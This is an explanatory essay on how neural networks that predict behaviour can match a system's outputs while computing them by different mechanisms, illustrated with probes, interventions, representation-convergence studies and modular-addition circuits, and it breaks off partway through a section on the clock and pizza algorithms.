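# Neural networks that predict behaviour by a different process from the one that produced it

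## What it means to match a system's behaviour by a different process

Two systems can give the same answers by different processes. Two schoolchildren, Ada and Ben, might both answer 85 when asked for 47 + 38. Ada adds 7 and 8, writes down the 5, carries the 1 and adds it to the 4 and the 3. Ben rounds 38 up to 40, adds that to 47 to get 87, and subtracts the extra 2. A teacher who sees only their answers cannot tell which method either child used, or whether one of them used a calculator. The answer is a system's output. Its mechanism consists of the internal variables (Ada's carried 1, Ben's extra 2) and the causal steps that turn inputs into outputs.

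Neural networks that predict behaviour pose the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers train such networks on records of people's choices, signals in a circuit or planets moving round a star, and the predictions can become very accurate. The steps inside the network may still have little in common with the generating process, meaning the steps by which the original system produced the recorded behaviour. Such a network is a predictor, which gives the probability of the system's next output from the system's past outputs and inputs. Some people want to use predictors as stand-ins for the original systems in research, decisions or control. The mechanism of a stand-in matters a good deal, because two systems that have agreed on every case so far can differ on the next one.

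### Training scores only the outputs

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters. Deep networks have billions of them, which an automatic procedure tunes on large datasets, and they can approximate any continuous function, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes. To make a predictor, researchers usually start from random parameters, feed the network a stretch of recorded behaviour, and compare its probabilities for what comes next with what actually came next. The usual penalty, or loss, for one observation is

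loss = −log p(what the system did | what came before)

The loss is about 0.11 if the network gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss, and repeats this many times.

Suppose the records are Ada's homework, and on sums like 47 + 38 she forgets the carry one time in ten and writes 75. The predictor with the lowest average loss gives 85 a probability of 0.9 and 75 a probability of 0.1. The loss is computed only from the predicted probabilities and Ada's written answers, not from the steps that produced either. A network that carries, and drops the carry at the right rate, therefore scores as well as one that looks up two stored answers and weights them nine to one. Training shapes the network's internal process only through its effect on the output probabilities, so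 even a perfect score would not show which process the network uses.

Large language models are trained in the same way on text, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that people understand the training objective well because people wrote it. The algorithms are less well understood, since nobody specifies them in advance. The philosophers Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that components of a network take on specialised roles during training that its programmers do not usually anticipate. Even the people who built a predictor therefore have to study it empirically to find out how it works.

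### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr set out the standard vocabulary for this in a 1982 book on vision, using a supermarket cash register as his example.

Marr called an account of what a system computes, and why, its computational theory. A cash register adds because the rules of shopping require addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. Explaining how the register adds requires specifying a representation and an algorithm. Thirty-seven can be written as 37 in decimal or 100101 in binary. Powers of 10 are easier to recognise in decimal, and powers of 2 in binary. Several algorithms will usually work with the same notation. The last level of description is the hardware, such as wires and transistors or nerve cells.

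Marr wrote that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the cash register. Pocket calculators also mostly worked in decimal. So Ada and the calculator may differ only in hardware, while Ada and Ben have the same kind of brain but use different algorithms.

This is why "it works by a different mechanism" can be an empty statement. At the hardware level it is true of every network and every person, since networks run on chips and people on neurons. At the algorithm level it can be false, so it is worth testing, and if it is true it has consequences, such as different errors. Ben will never forget a carry, but he may well forget to subtract the extra 2 and answer 87. A predictor diverges from the process that generated the behaviour when their outputs match but their algorithms differ.

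Whether two processes count as different depends partly on how finely we describe them. Ada and Ben both work out the sum from its digits if we describe their methods coarsely, but no two children add in the same way if we describe their methods finely enough. A claim that two systems use different processes is therefore only as good as the variable or step it identifies as computed by one system and not the other, such as a carry, a position or a velocity.

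### Reading internal activity with probes

A probe is a simple model that researchers fit to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. To look for information about the carry in a network that adds numbers, they would run the network on thousands of sums, record one layer's activity for each sum as a list of numbers h, and fit a formula such as Wh + b to separate the sums that need a carry from those that don't. If the formula also works on new sums, that layer contains information about the carry.

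Information can be readable from a network without the network using it. Ben never carries, for example, but both numbers are on his paper, so a reader can work out the carry by adding 7 and 8 and seeing that they make more than ten.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that this happens in trained networks. The researchers trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of them only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe read verb tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on an equally large ordinary sample and 50% for chance. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers started from random vectors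 instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

They also built an artificial task in which the probed feature was certain to be irrelevant. The network judged whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c into half of the strings at random, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

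*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, recommends simple probes and a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The control is to fit the same probe to random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A very flexible probe can find almost anything. The survey cites a 2025 result that a complex enough mapping can match even an untrained, randomly initialised network to any causal model the researcher chooses. When a probe fails, the quantity may be absent, or it may be present in a form that the probe cannot read. The survey treats probes mainly as a source of hypotheses, which seems right for comparing mechanisms.

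### Changing internal activity

In a causal intervention, researchers change a network's internal activity and observe how its output changes. If we rub out Ada's carried 1 before she gets to the tens column, she answers 75. If we rub out Ben's note about the extra 2, he answers 87. The children gave the same answer when we left their working alone, but the interventions show that they used different methods.

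One way to do this in a network is to take the direction w that a probe has found and remove it from the activity:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If performance drops after researchers remove information from a network's activity, the network was using that information, provided that the removal did not damage anything else. Researchers can also test this by patching, which means copying part of the activity from one run into another. For example, a network might correctly answer 73 to 42 + 31, a sum with no carry. If it answers 83 once researchers copy in the supposed carry activity from 47 + 38, that activity acts as a carried 1.

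Interventions of this kind also test claims about circuits. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a given computation, described as connected steps. It is necessary for a behaviour if disabling it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the rest of the network receives activity from a corrupted input. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. The source of the remaining variance is often unclear, and could be a second method running alongside the circuit's.

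Negative results also need care. If the output stays the same after researchers remove some information, Ravichander and colleagues would conclude that the network does not need that information for the task. Barez and colleagues warn that the network may still have used it, and that a redundant copy or another pathway compensated for its removal. Both can be right, since "does not need" is a weaker claim than "does not use". A claim of divergence requires the stronger one, because a network that has two routes to the same sum, one of which involves carrying, may give the same output when carrying is removed even though the intact network carries.

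Identifying a part of a network that affects its behaviour is also not enough to identify the mechanism. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that many studies locate a component with a causal effect but never say what operation it performs. They cite work on factual recall in which researchers located the layers that carry a fact, but found that intervening there was not necessarily an effective way to edit it. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes "localization illusions", in which an intervention leads researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network. It also notes that the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

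### Testing outside the training distribution

The remaining method tests the network's behaviour out of distribution, without examining or changing its inside. The training distribution is the range of situations the training data came from, and anything beyond it is out of distribution. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information they depend on. He had applied this to two algorithms that he and Tomaso Poggio had proposed for combining the images from the two eyes, both based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception provided evidence against the first as an account of the brain and for something close to the second.

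The obvious way to test a network trained on two-digit sums is to give it five-digit sums. It will fail if it stored answers, but may succeed if it learned a general carrying procedure. The stored answers would be a shortcut, a regularity in the data that gives good predictions without the computation the task was meant to require.

Shortcuts can go undetected through a lot of ordinary testing. Kästner and Crook describe CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Reliability tests had not revealed this problem. A study of the network's insides explained it by finding neurons that respond both to a picture of a thing and to its written name.

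Somebody can also create the unusual situation by acting on the system. An essay in The Transmitter gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels and can also cause headaches. A predictor could learn to use the headaches to forecast whether a patient's Parkinson's symptoms will ease. If the patients were given a painkiller, its forecasts would fail, though L-DOPA would work as before. A predictor that included the dopamine step would still be right. The essay adds that making predictions that hold up under such changes may be necessary for having captured the cause, but does not by itself reveal what the cause is.

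Rare cases can be informative even when they lie inside the training distribution. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. Someone who counts one letter at a time has no reason to do so much worse at 29. The model presumably did better with 30 because that number is more common in text. Newer models may not make this mistake, but the error pattern shows that outputs alone can reveal a difference in process.

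Such tests cannot show which step differs. A network may fail on five-digit sums because it never learned to carry, or because it carries correctly but loses track of its position in a long input. Passing shows only that the network matches the system's behaviour in the situations tested.

### Known and unknown generating processes

Probes, interventions and unusual inputs all yield facts about the predictor. To show that it works differently from the process that generated the behaviour, researchers also need facts about that process, which are sometimes easy to get and sometimes nearly impossible.

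When researchers write the generating process themselves, as with arithmetic, simulated planets or simulated neurons, they know all its variables and steps and can look for each one in the network. They can also run a recovery test, in which they fit a model to data from a known process and check whether the fitted model contains that process. A recovery test checks the methods as well as the models. Vilas and colleagues want researchers to ask how likely a method is to show that a supposed mechanism is absent when it is absent, and they suggest trying methods on systems of known design.

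No such list exists for people. Ku and colleagues describe how psychologists infer mental processes from outputs, namely reaction times, patterns of error and judgments of similarity. Neuroscientists can record and stimulate brain tissue, but when Ada adds in her head, nobody can find the carried 1 and erase it. Researchers usually compare a network with a cognitive model, a small set of equations proposed as an account of how people perform the task. If the network and the equations disagree, either could be wrong about people.

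*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that many findings once taken as evidence that people think by manipulating symbols are no longer persuasive, because modern neural networks show similar behaviour. If two different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, observing it in people doesn't show which one people use. For the same reason, a network's humanlike answers don't prove that it uses a humanlike process. This applies to Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments. Researchers can examine its internals, but they have no list of human steps to compare them with.

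It is still easier to show that two processes differ than to show that they are the same. Suppose a predictor has matched people's answers on a task, and an experimenter then reverses the instructions. If people reverse their answers and the predictor does not, its process must differ from theirs in some way, even if we don't know what theirs is. If the predictor also reverses its answers, it has matched their output on one more test, but we still don't know whether it uses the same process.

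## Why accurate prediction leaves the mechanism open

A predictor's average loss has two parts, and neither refers to how the predictor works. Write h for a history, meaning everything the predictor receives before the next output. Write p(y | h) for the true probability that the system then does y, and q(y | h) for the predictor's probability. Over a very long record,

average loss = H + Σ p(h) · KL(h)

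where the sum runs over all histories and p(h) is how often each one occurs. H is the entropy of the behaviour, the average of −log p(y | h). It measures how unpredictable the system would remain to someone who knew its true probabilities. KL(h) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in spite of its name measures a gap between probabilities and not between mechanisms:

KL(h) = Σ p(y | h) · log [p(y | h) / q(y | h)]

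This second sum runs over the possible outputs y. It is zero when the predictor's probabilities equal the true ones and positive otherwise. For Ada, who forgets the carry one time in ten, H is 0.325. A predictor that assigns her a 20% error rate has an average loss of 0.362, of which 0.037 is KL. A predictor with the right rate has an average loss of 0.325, the lowest possible for a predictor given only the addition problems.

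Any two mechanisms that give the same probabilities after every history therefore get the same score, and no amount of data will distinguish them. If a history never occurs in the data, p(h) is zero and the network's predictions there don't affect the loss. Rare histories affect it very little. If a history occurs once in a million observations and the KL divergence there is as large as 5, it adds 0.000005 to the average loss.

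Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this with a process they had written themselves. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. These strings obey two rules. The numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the network openings such as abaa, which break the second rule and so never occur in the data, and checked whether its completions still obeyed the first. On average, 43.7% did. They also trained one network with extra examples that encouraged keeping the first rule and another with examples that discouraged it. All three networks reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings, but they differed widely in how often they kept the first rule after openings like abaa. The researchers tested the networks only by changing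 the inputs and did not look inside them.

They also proved a result about situations that occur, but very rarely. Language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. For one family of processes that produces this ability, they constructed a second distribution that is arbitrarily close to the original in KL divergence but lacks the ability on long prompts.

Low loss does guarantee a good deal about outputs. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising the loss on single tokens also makes longer stretches of generated text hard for any recurrent neural network (RNN) of limited size to tell from the training text. The RNN, a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next, receives only the text as input, not the process that produced it.

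### A running value and a list of five payoffs

Suppose a machine pays out an amount r between 0 and 1 every round. A person watches it, keeps an estimate Q of what it is worth, and after each payoff updates the estimate by

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where α, the learning rate, is 0.5. Each payoff pulls the estimate halfway towards itself. The person then bets on the next round with a probability given by the logistic function of 3(Q − 0.5):

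P(bet) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3(Q − 0.5)))

This comes to 50% when Q is 0.5 and 82% when Q is 1.

The person remembers one number and none of the individual payoffs. But if we substitute the update rule into itself, we see that Q is a weighted sum of past payoffs: 0.5 times the latest, 0.25 times the one before, 0.125 times the one before that, and so on. So instead of the running value, a predictor can keep the last five payoffs, apply these weights, and fill in 0.5 for everything earlier. The earlier payoffs have a total weight of 0.5^5 = 0.031, and their average is at most 0.5 away from the value filled in, so the predictor's estimate of Q is off by at most 0.016. The logistic function has a slope of at most 0.75 here, so the predicted probability is off by at most about 1.2 percentage points.

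Choice data would hardly distinguish the two models. The KL divergence between them is at most about 0.00027 per choice. Even if the error were at its largest on every choice, a researcher would need around 11,000 choices to expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the true model.

A probe would recover Q from the predictor to within 0.016, because the predictor computes nearly the same number as an intermediate step. But the person carries Q from one round to the next, whereas the predictor stores the payoffs and recomputes its weighted sum from them each round. If we could add 0.2 to the person's Q between rounds, half of the change would remain after the next payoff and a quarter after the one following it. If we add 0.2 to the predictor's weighted sum, the change is gone a round later.

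Now suppose the person starts to learn more slowly, with α = 0.1, so that payoffs more than five rounds old have a total weight of 0.9^5 = 0.59. If the machine has paid 1 for a long time and then pays 0 five times in a row, a person with the old learning rate bets with a probability of 0.197, and the predictor gives 0.190. The slower learner's Q is 0.59, so this person bets with a probability of 0.57, but the predictor still gives 0.19.

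A predictor that used the update rule with α fixed at 0.5 would also fail here, but changing α to 0.1 would fix it. No single parameter would correct the five-payoff predictor. Even with the right weights for a slow learner, it could be wrong by up to 22 percentage points, because the person's choice now depends mostly on what happened before the five payoffs it uses.

### A history in place of a hidden state

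The five-payoff predictor receives the same payoffs as the person, but many systems have internal variables that never appear in the record, such as the velocity of a pendulum in a series of photographs. It takes two photographs, taken a moment apart, to show which way the pendulum is swinging. A predictor can therefore forecast the swing from recent positions without having a variable for velocity.

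The mathematician Floris Takens proved a general version of this in 1981. Take one measured quantity x and collect its recent values into a list, known as a delay embedding:

(x at time t, x at time t − δ, x at time t − 2δ, …)

The theorem covers deterministic systems that have settled onto an attractor, the set of states they keep moving through in the long run. For almost any choice of measured quantity, a long enough list of its past values corresponds to exactly one hidden state, and the correspondence is smooth in both directions. A list is long enough if it has more than twice as many values as the attractor has dimensions. The past values of a single output therefore determine the future as fully as the hidden state would.

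Rupe, Vesselinov and Crutchfield (2022), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems*, illustrate this with the Lorenz system, three equations that make the variables x, y and z move chaotically. They discarded y and z and plotted lists of seven values of x, which produced a squashed version of the original attractor with approximately the same geometry. They also used analog forecasting, an old method that finds the past moment most like the present one and uses what happened next as the forecast, without the equations of motion or any values of y or z.

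Rupe and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind and physics-based models are more alike than people assume, since the history does implicitly what the physical model does explicitly. They use this to explain why models learned from data often beat physical ones in hydrology, where most of what matters is underground and unmeasured. They are right that recent values of x contain the information y and z would have added. But the two methods still reach their predictions by different steps, and this matters as soon as the system changes. If someone alters a constant in the Lorenz equations, a physicist can alter the same constant in the model, while the analog forecaster's record still describes an attractor that the system has left.

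Takens's theorem assumes noiseless measurements and a system whose laws stay fixed. Human behaviour meets neither condition, so the theorem gives reason to expect that past behaviour contains a lot of information about people's hidden states, but doesn't guarantee that it contains all the information about them.

### Predicting a text and producing it

In his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, gave another reason to expect a network's process to differ from the one that produced the text. He argued that predicting a text can be harder than producing it, so a network that predicts well may have to do something the people who wrote the text never did.

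One of his examples is a list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext. A hash function scrambles a text into a string of characters in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to run a good one backwards. Whoever made the list picked each text, hashed it and printed the hash first. A network reading from left to right receives the hash and must predict the text, so to get the lowest possible loss it would have to break the hash function.

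Predicting ordinary prose poses milder versions of the same problem. An author may spend hours on a paragraph, but the network has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. It also has to work out which mistakes a writer will make, which the writer never has to do. Yudkowsky compares the network to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess their errors and perform them, without being error-prone herself. He concludes that it would be surprising if networks trained this way thought as humans do.

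*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to a book Yudkowsky later wrote with Nate Soares, describes the actress learning to predict each drunk in a bar individually. Getting drunk herself would make her worse at this, since she might confuse one drunk with another. The supplement also addresses the objection that people often predict an angry friend by letting themselves feel a little angry. It argues that this works because human brains share the same basic structure, so one person's brain can serve as a template for another's, whereas a network starts without such a template.

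Readers of the essay disputed its claim that the network's task is "harder than being an actual human". One commenter pointed out that a task has a definite difficulty only once someone sets a standard of performance. Predicting what your eyes will see next well enough to lead a normal life is easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly, but that comparison uses two different standards. Another commenter observed that the difference between the tasks matters more than which is harder if the question is whether networks think differently from people. This seems right, and most of the argument still holds.

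A bigger limitation is that the hash example concerns what the loss would reward in a network of unlimited ability. Real networks spread their probability over plausible texts instead of breaking hash functions, and they incur a loss for it. The argument therefore assumes that training pushes a network far enough for these extra demands to shape its mechanism, and that simulating the author isn't the most efficient way to meet them.

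Cole Wyeth takes up the second assumption in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, which is part of a proposal for AI safety. He accepts that prediction is generally harder than simulation, for a reason we can see with Ada. A program that simulates her gives one answer each time it runs, 85 or 75. But the loss depends on the probability of each answer, and estimating a 10% error rate to within about one percentage point takes around 900 runs. Even more runs are needed when the simulation also has to fit her past behaviour. The simplest method is to run the program many times and discard every run that doesn't match what Ada has written. If one run in a million matches, each usable run takes about a million attempts. A network that has to produce good probabilities with little compute may therefore do better with some other method.

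This reason doesn't apply to a deterministic agent. One run gives the only possible output, which has a probability of 1, so sampling and prediction are equally hard. People don't look deterministic from the outside, but Wyeth suggests giving the network recordings of their brain activity, so that its input nearly determines their behaviour. This would also remove the difficulty in the hash example, because a recording detailed enough to determine what the author types next would have to contain the plaintext. Wyeth adds that the input must also contain everything in the outside world that affects what the person does, which may be hard to achieve. Otherwise the network has to predict the world as well as the person.

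His reply removes one reason for a predictor to work differently from the person, but it doesn't supply a reason for it to work the same way. On a day when Ada makes no mistakes, her behaviour is deterministic, and a network that uses Ben's method predicts it perfectly with about the same amount of computation.

### Why training might find the same mechanism anyway

Many solutions can achieve a low loss, but training produces only one of them, and it may tend to produce one that resembles the process that generated the behaviour.

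More varied data leaves fewer solutions. If some of the people in the record learned at α = 0.1, the five-payoff predictor would soon predict less accurately than one that keeps a running value. One choice by a slow learner after the run of 1s and 0s described above is as much evidence against the five-payoff predictor as more than a thousand choices by a fast learner. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) generalise this into the multitask scaling hypothesis: fewer internal representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so networks that learn more tasks have less room to differ. They add that large networks are more likely than small ones to be able to reach the best solution, so two large networks should more often find the same one.

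*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) supports the first idea with a theorem, but convergence depends on the tasks together covering every dimension of variation that underlies the data. Researchers can arrange this when they have written the process that generates the data, but they cannot check it when the data come from people. Even a large dataset may miss some of these dimensions if it repeats the same kind of situation.

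Training may also favour simple solutions. The ordinary network of Reizinger and colleagues often kept the first rule on strange strings, although nothing in the loss rewarded it for doing so. They attribute this to inductive biases, which are tendencies that come from a network's design and training procedure. If they favour simple solutions and the generating process is simple, training could well find that process.

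But how simple a solution is depends on the system that implements it. An RNN can hold Q in its internal state and update it. A transformer receives the whole list of payoffs at once, so a weighted sum of the recent ones may be simpler for it. The argument from simplicity therefore assumes that the original system uses the solution that is simple for the network. This assumption is more plausible when the original system follows a short physical law than when it is a brain.

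### Whether networks come to share representations

Researchers can also compare the representations inside different networks to see whether they are becoming alike. Here, a representation is the list of numbers a network produces internally for an input, and two networks have similar representations if they treat the same inputs as similar. Huh and colleagues argue that representations are becoming alike, and propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this model the platonic representation, after Plato's theory of ideal forms.

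"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks also represented images more similarly. It then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it found the pictures closest to it in the vision model and the captions closest to its caption in the language model, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. Better language models overlapped more with the vision models. The paper also cites evidence that networks' representations resemble the brain's, perhaps because both face similar problems.

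Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with the size of a network even when there is no similarity. Scores that compare all the distances between items rise when representations have more dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and a deeper network has more pairs and so more chances for a lucky match. To correct for both, the team shuffled which caption went with which picture, recomputed the final score many times, and counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones.

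Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, one widely used global similarity score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability; afterwards, the correlation was 0.45. The correlation for overlap between nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. So as models improve, their representations increasingly match in which items are close to each other, but there is little evidence that they match in the distances. The researchers call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

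*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) disputes part of this, arguing that the correction can itself remove the global trend when researchers apply it to a maximum over layers. That would leave global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

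Recent tests on language models suggest that the agreement is mostly in how they process inputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input before the model reaches a decision, and it was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained networks with random parameters had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity may come from shared design. The problems that Gröger and colleagues found with CKA are a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

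*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that related concepts clustered together in three of the four models tested, but synonyms disguised by different wording did so in only one. These results fit a deeper agreement between the models about meaning less well than they fit shared statistics about which words occur together, though the paper leaves the question open.

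There is also a theorem that links outputs to representations, and it is weaker than it first appears. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied networks whose last step has the form

q(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

where f(x) is the network's final representation of the input and g(y) is a list of numbers for each possible output. Most language models fit this description. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their representations use all the available dimensions, then one network's f is a linear transformation of the other's.

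The guarantee fails if the probabilities are only nearly the same. To prove this, Nielsen and colleagues take a network and build a second one by swapping the lists g(y) among the outputs and moving each f(x) so that it still points towards the right answer. As all the g(y) are made longer, both networks approach certainty in the same answers and the KL between them falls towards zero, but their f's stay as different as before. The team also found real image classifiers that performed about equally well with dissimilar representations, but in experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations. The proof relies on answers that are almost certain, so it applies less directly to noisy human choices.

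The exact version of the theorem also covers only f(x), the final result of the network's computation, and doesn't constrain the steps that produce it. More generally, two systems can have similar representations but arrive at them by different steps. If we asked Ada and Ben which sums go together, both might put 47 + 38 next to 46 + 39, because both sums equal 85. Their nearest neighbours would match perfectly, even though one of them adds by carrying and the other by rounding up and subtracting.

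Most of this evidence also compares networks with each other, and networks can agree because they have learned the same regularities from similar data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that such agreement is not enough to show that networks represent the reality behind the data, because it could come from a correlation they have all learned. A network that predicts human behaviour needs to be compared with the person whose behaviour it predicts.

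## Circuit analysis of networks that do arithmetic

Researchers who generate the sums used to train a network know exactly how the answers were produced. Much of this work uses modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed value, the modulus. A clock face has a modulus of 12, so seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. To prepare this training example, a computer adds 8 and 7 to get 15, then subtracts 12 to get 3. The network receives only the two numbers and the answer.

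### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They then examined the network's parameters and activity and found that it performed the addition as rotation.

On a clock face the hours are 30° apart, so 8 sits at 240° and 7 at 210°. Turning through both angles makes 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and it adds two angles by multiplying these coordinates:

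cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The score is highest, at 1, when the two angles match.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next one 0.998. The network widens this gap by using several circles at once. On a circle of frequency k, consecutive numbers are k times 3.2° apart, so each circle has the numbers in a different order. The main network in the study used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

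Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these waves by removing frequencies from its output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies sharply raised the loss. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. The last layer of neurons influenced the answer through only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping just those ten halved the loss. Deleting them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

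These results make it unlikely that the network uses a second method alongside the rotations. The data came from adding the inputs and subtracting the modulus, which involves no angles, so the network clearly predicts the data by a different process from the one that produced them.

During its first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training pairs and failed on the test pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the rotation circuit, while its loss on both sets of pairs stayed flat. Weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller parameters during training, eventually removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on the test pairs then jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and it did not happen without weight decay or something similar. For thousands of passes, the network kept giving the same correct answers to the training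 pairs while its method changed from looking them up to computing them.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change in a network's design can change the method it learns. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59. The networks differed in their attention, which sets how much each position in the input contributes to the next step. One had ordinary attention, which varies with the input, and the other had constant attention. Both learned to add perfectly and placed the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention appeared to add angles as described above, a method Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. The network with constant attention used a different method, which they call the pizza algorithm.

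The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 8 + 7, the average of the points at 240° and 210° lies inside the circle in the direction of 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, or 3 o'clock. The average sometimes points the opposite way from half the sum, but doubling the angle turns that half-turn difference into a full turn, so the answer is the same. For 10 + 1, the average points to 345°, which doubles to 690°, the same as 330°, or 11 o'clock. All pairs with the same answer have averages on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc into slices. The method needs only averages and absolute values, which ordinary layers of neurons compute easily, while multiplying two inputs is harder for a network with fixed attention.

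With only one circle, the pizza algorithm cannot add numbers that lie on opposite sides of it. For 1 + 7, the points lie at 30° and 210°, so their average is the centre, which has no direction. The pairs 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 also average to the centre, although the three answers are 8, 10 and 12, so the network needs other circles to distinguish them.

On a 12-hour clock, another circle of the same kind would not help with 1 + 7. An odd frequency leaves the two points opposite each other, and an even one puts the answers 8 and 2 in the same place. But Zhong and colleagues also found "accompanying pizzas", circles on which the angles are doubled. There 1 and 7 both sit at 60°, and so does their average. The network favours the answer opposite this direction on the original circle, which is 8, at 240°. For numbers close together, the same rule favours a wrong answer, so the accompanying circle must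 have less weight than the original one. It had little influence in the trained network. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not so on the others.

The researchers tested this account by removing all but one circle from the fixed-attention network's representation of its inputs. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. Keeping three circles raised its accuracy to 91.4%, while the network with ordinary attention still got every sum right with three circles. With one circle, the pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

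The intact networks also differed in how they scored the right answer. The fixed-attention network scored it higher when the two numbers were close together on its circles, whereas the other network's score hardly depended on the distance. Someone could not have told the networks apart from their top answers alone, but might have noticed a difference in their full probabilities without looking inside either one. Two mechanisms can therefore have almost the same loss but differ in how confident their predictions are.

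Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from fixed to ordinary and saw a sharp switch from pizza to clock. But only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not determine how those networks added.

### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

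McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem breaks a problem about one large modulus into problems about its factors. For example, since 12 is 3 × 4, we can find 8 + 7 on a 12-hour clock from the sum's remainders when divided by 3 and 4. These are 0 and 3, and the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 3.

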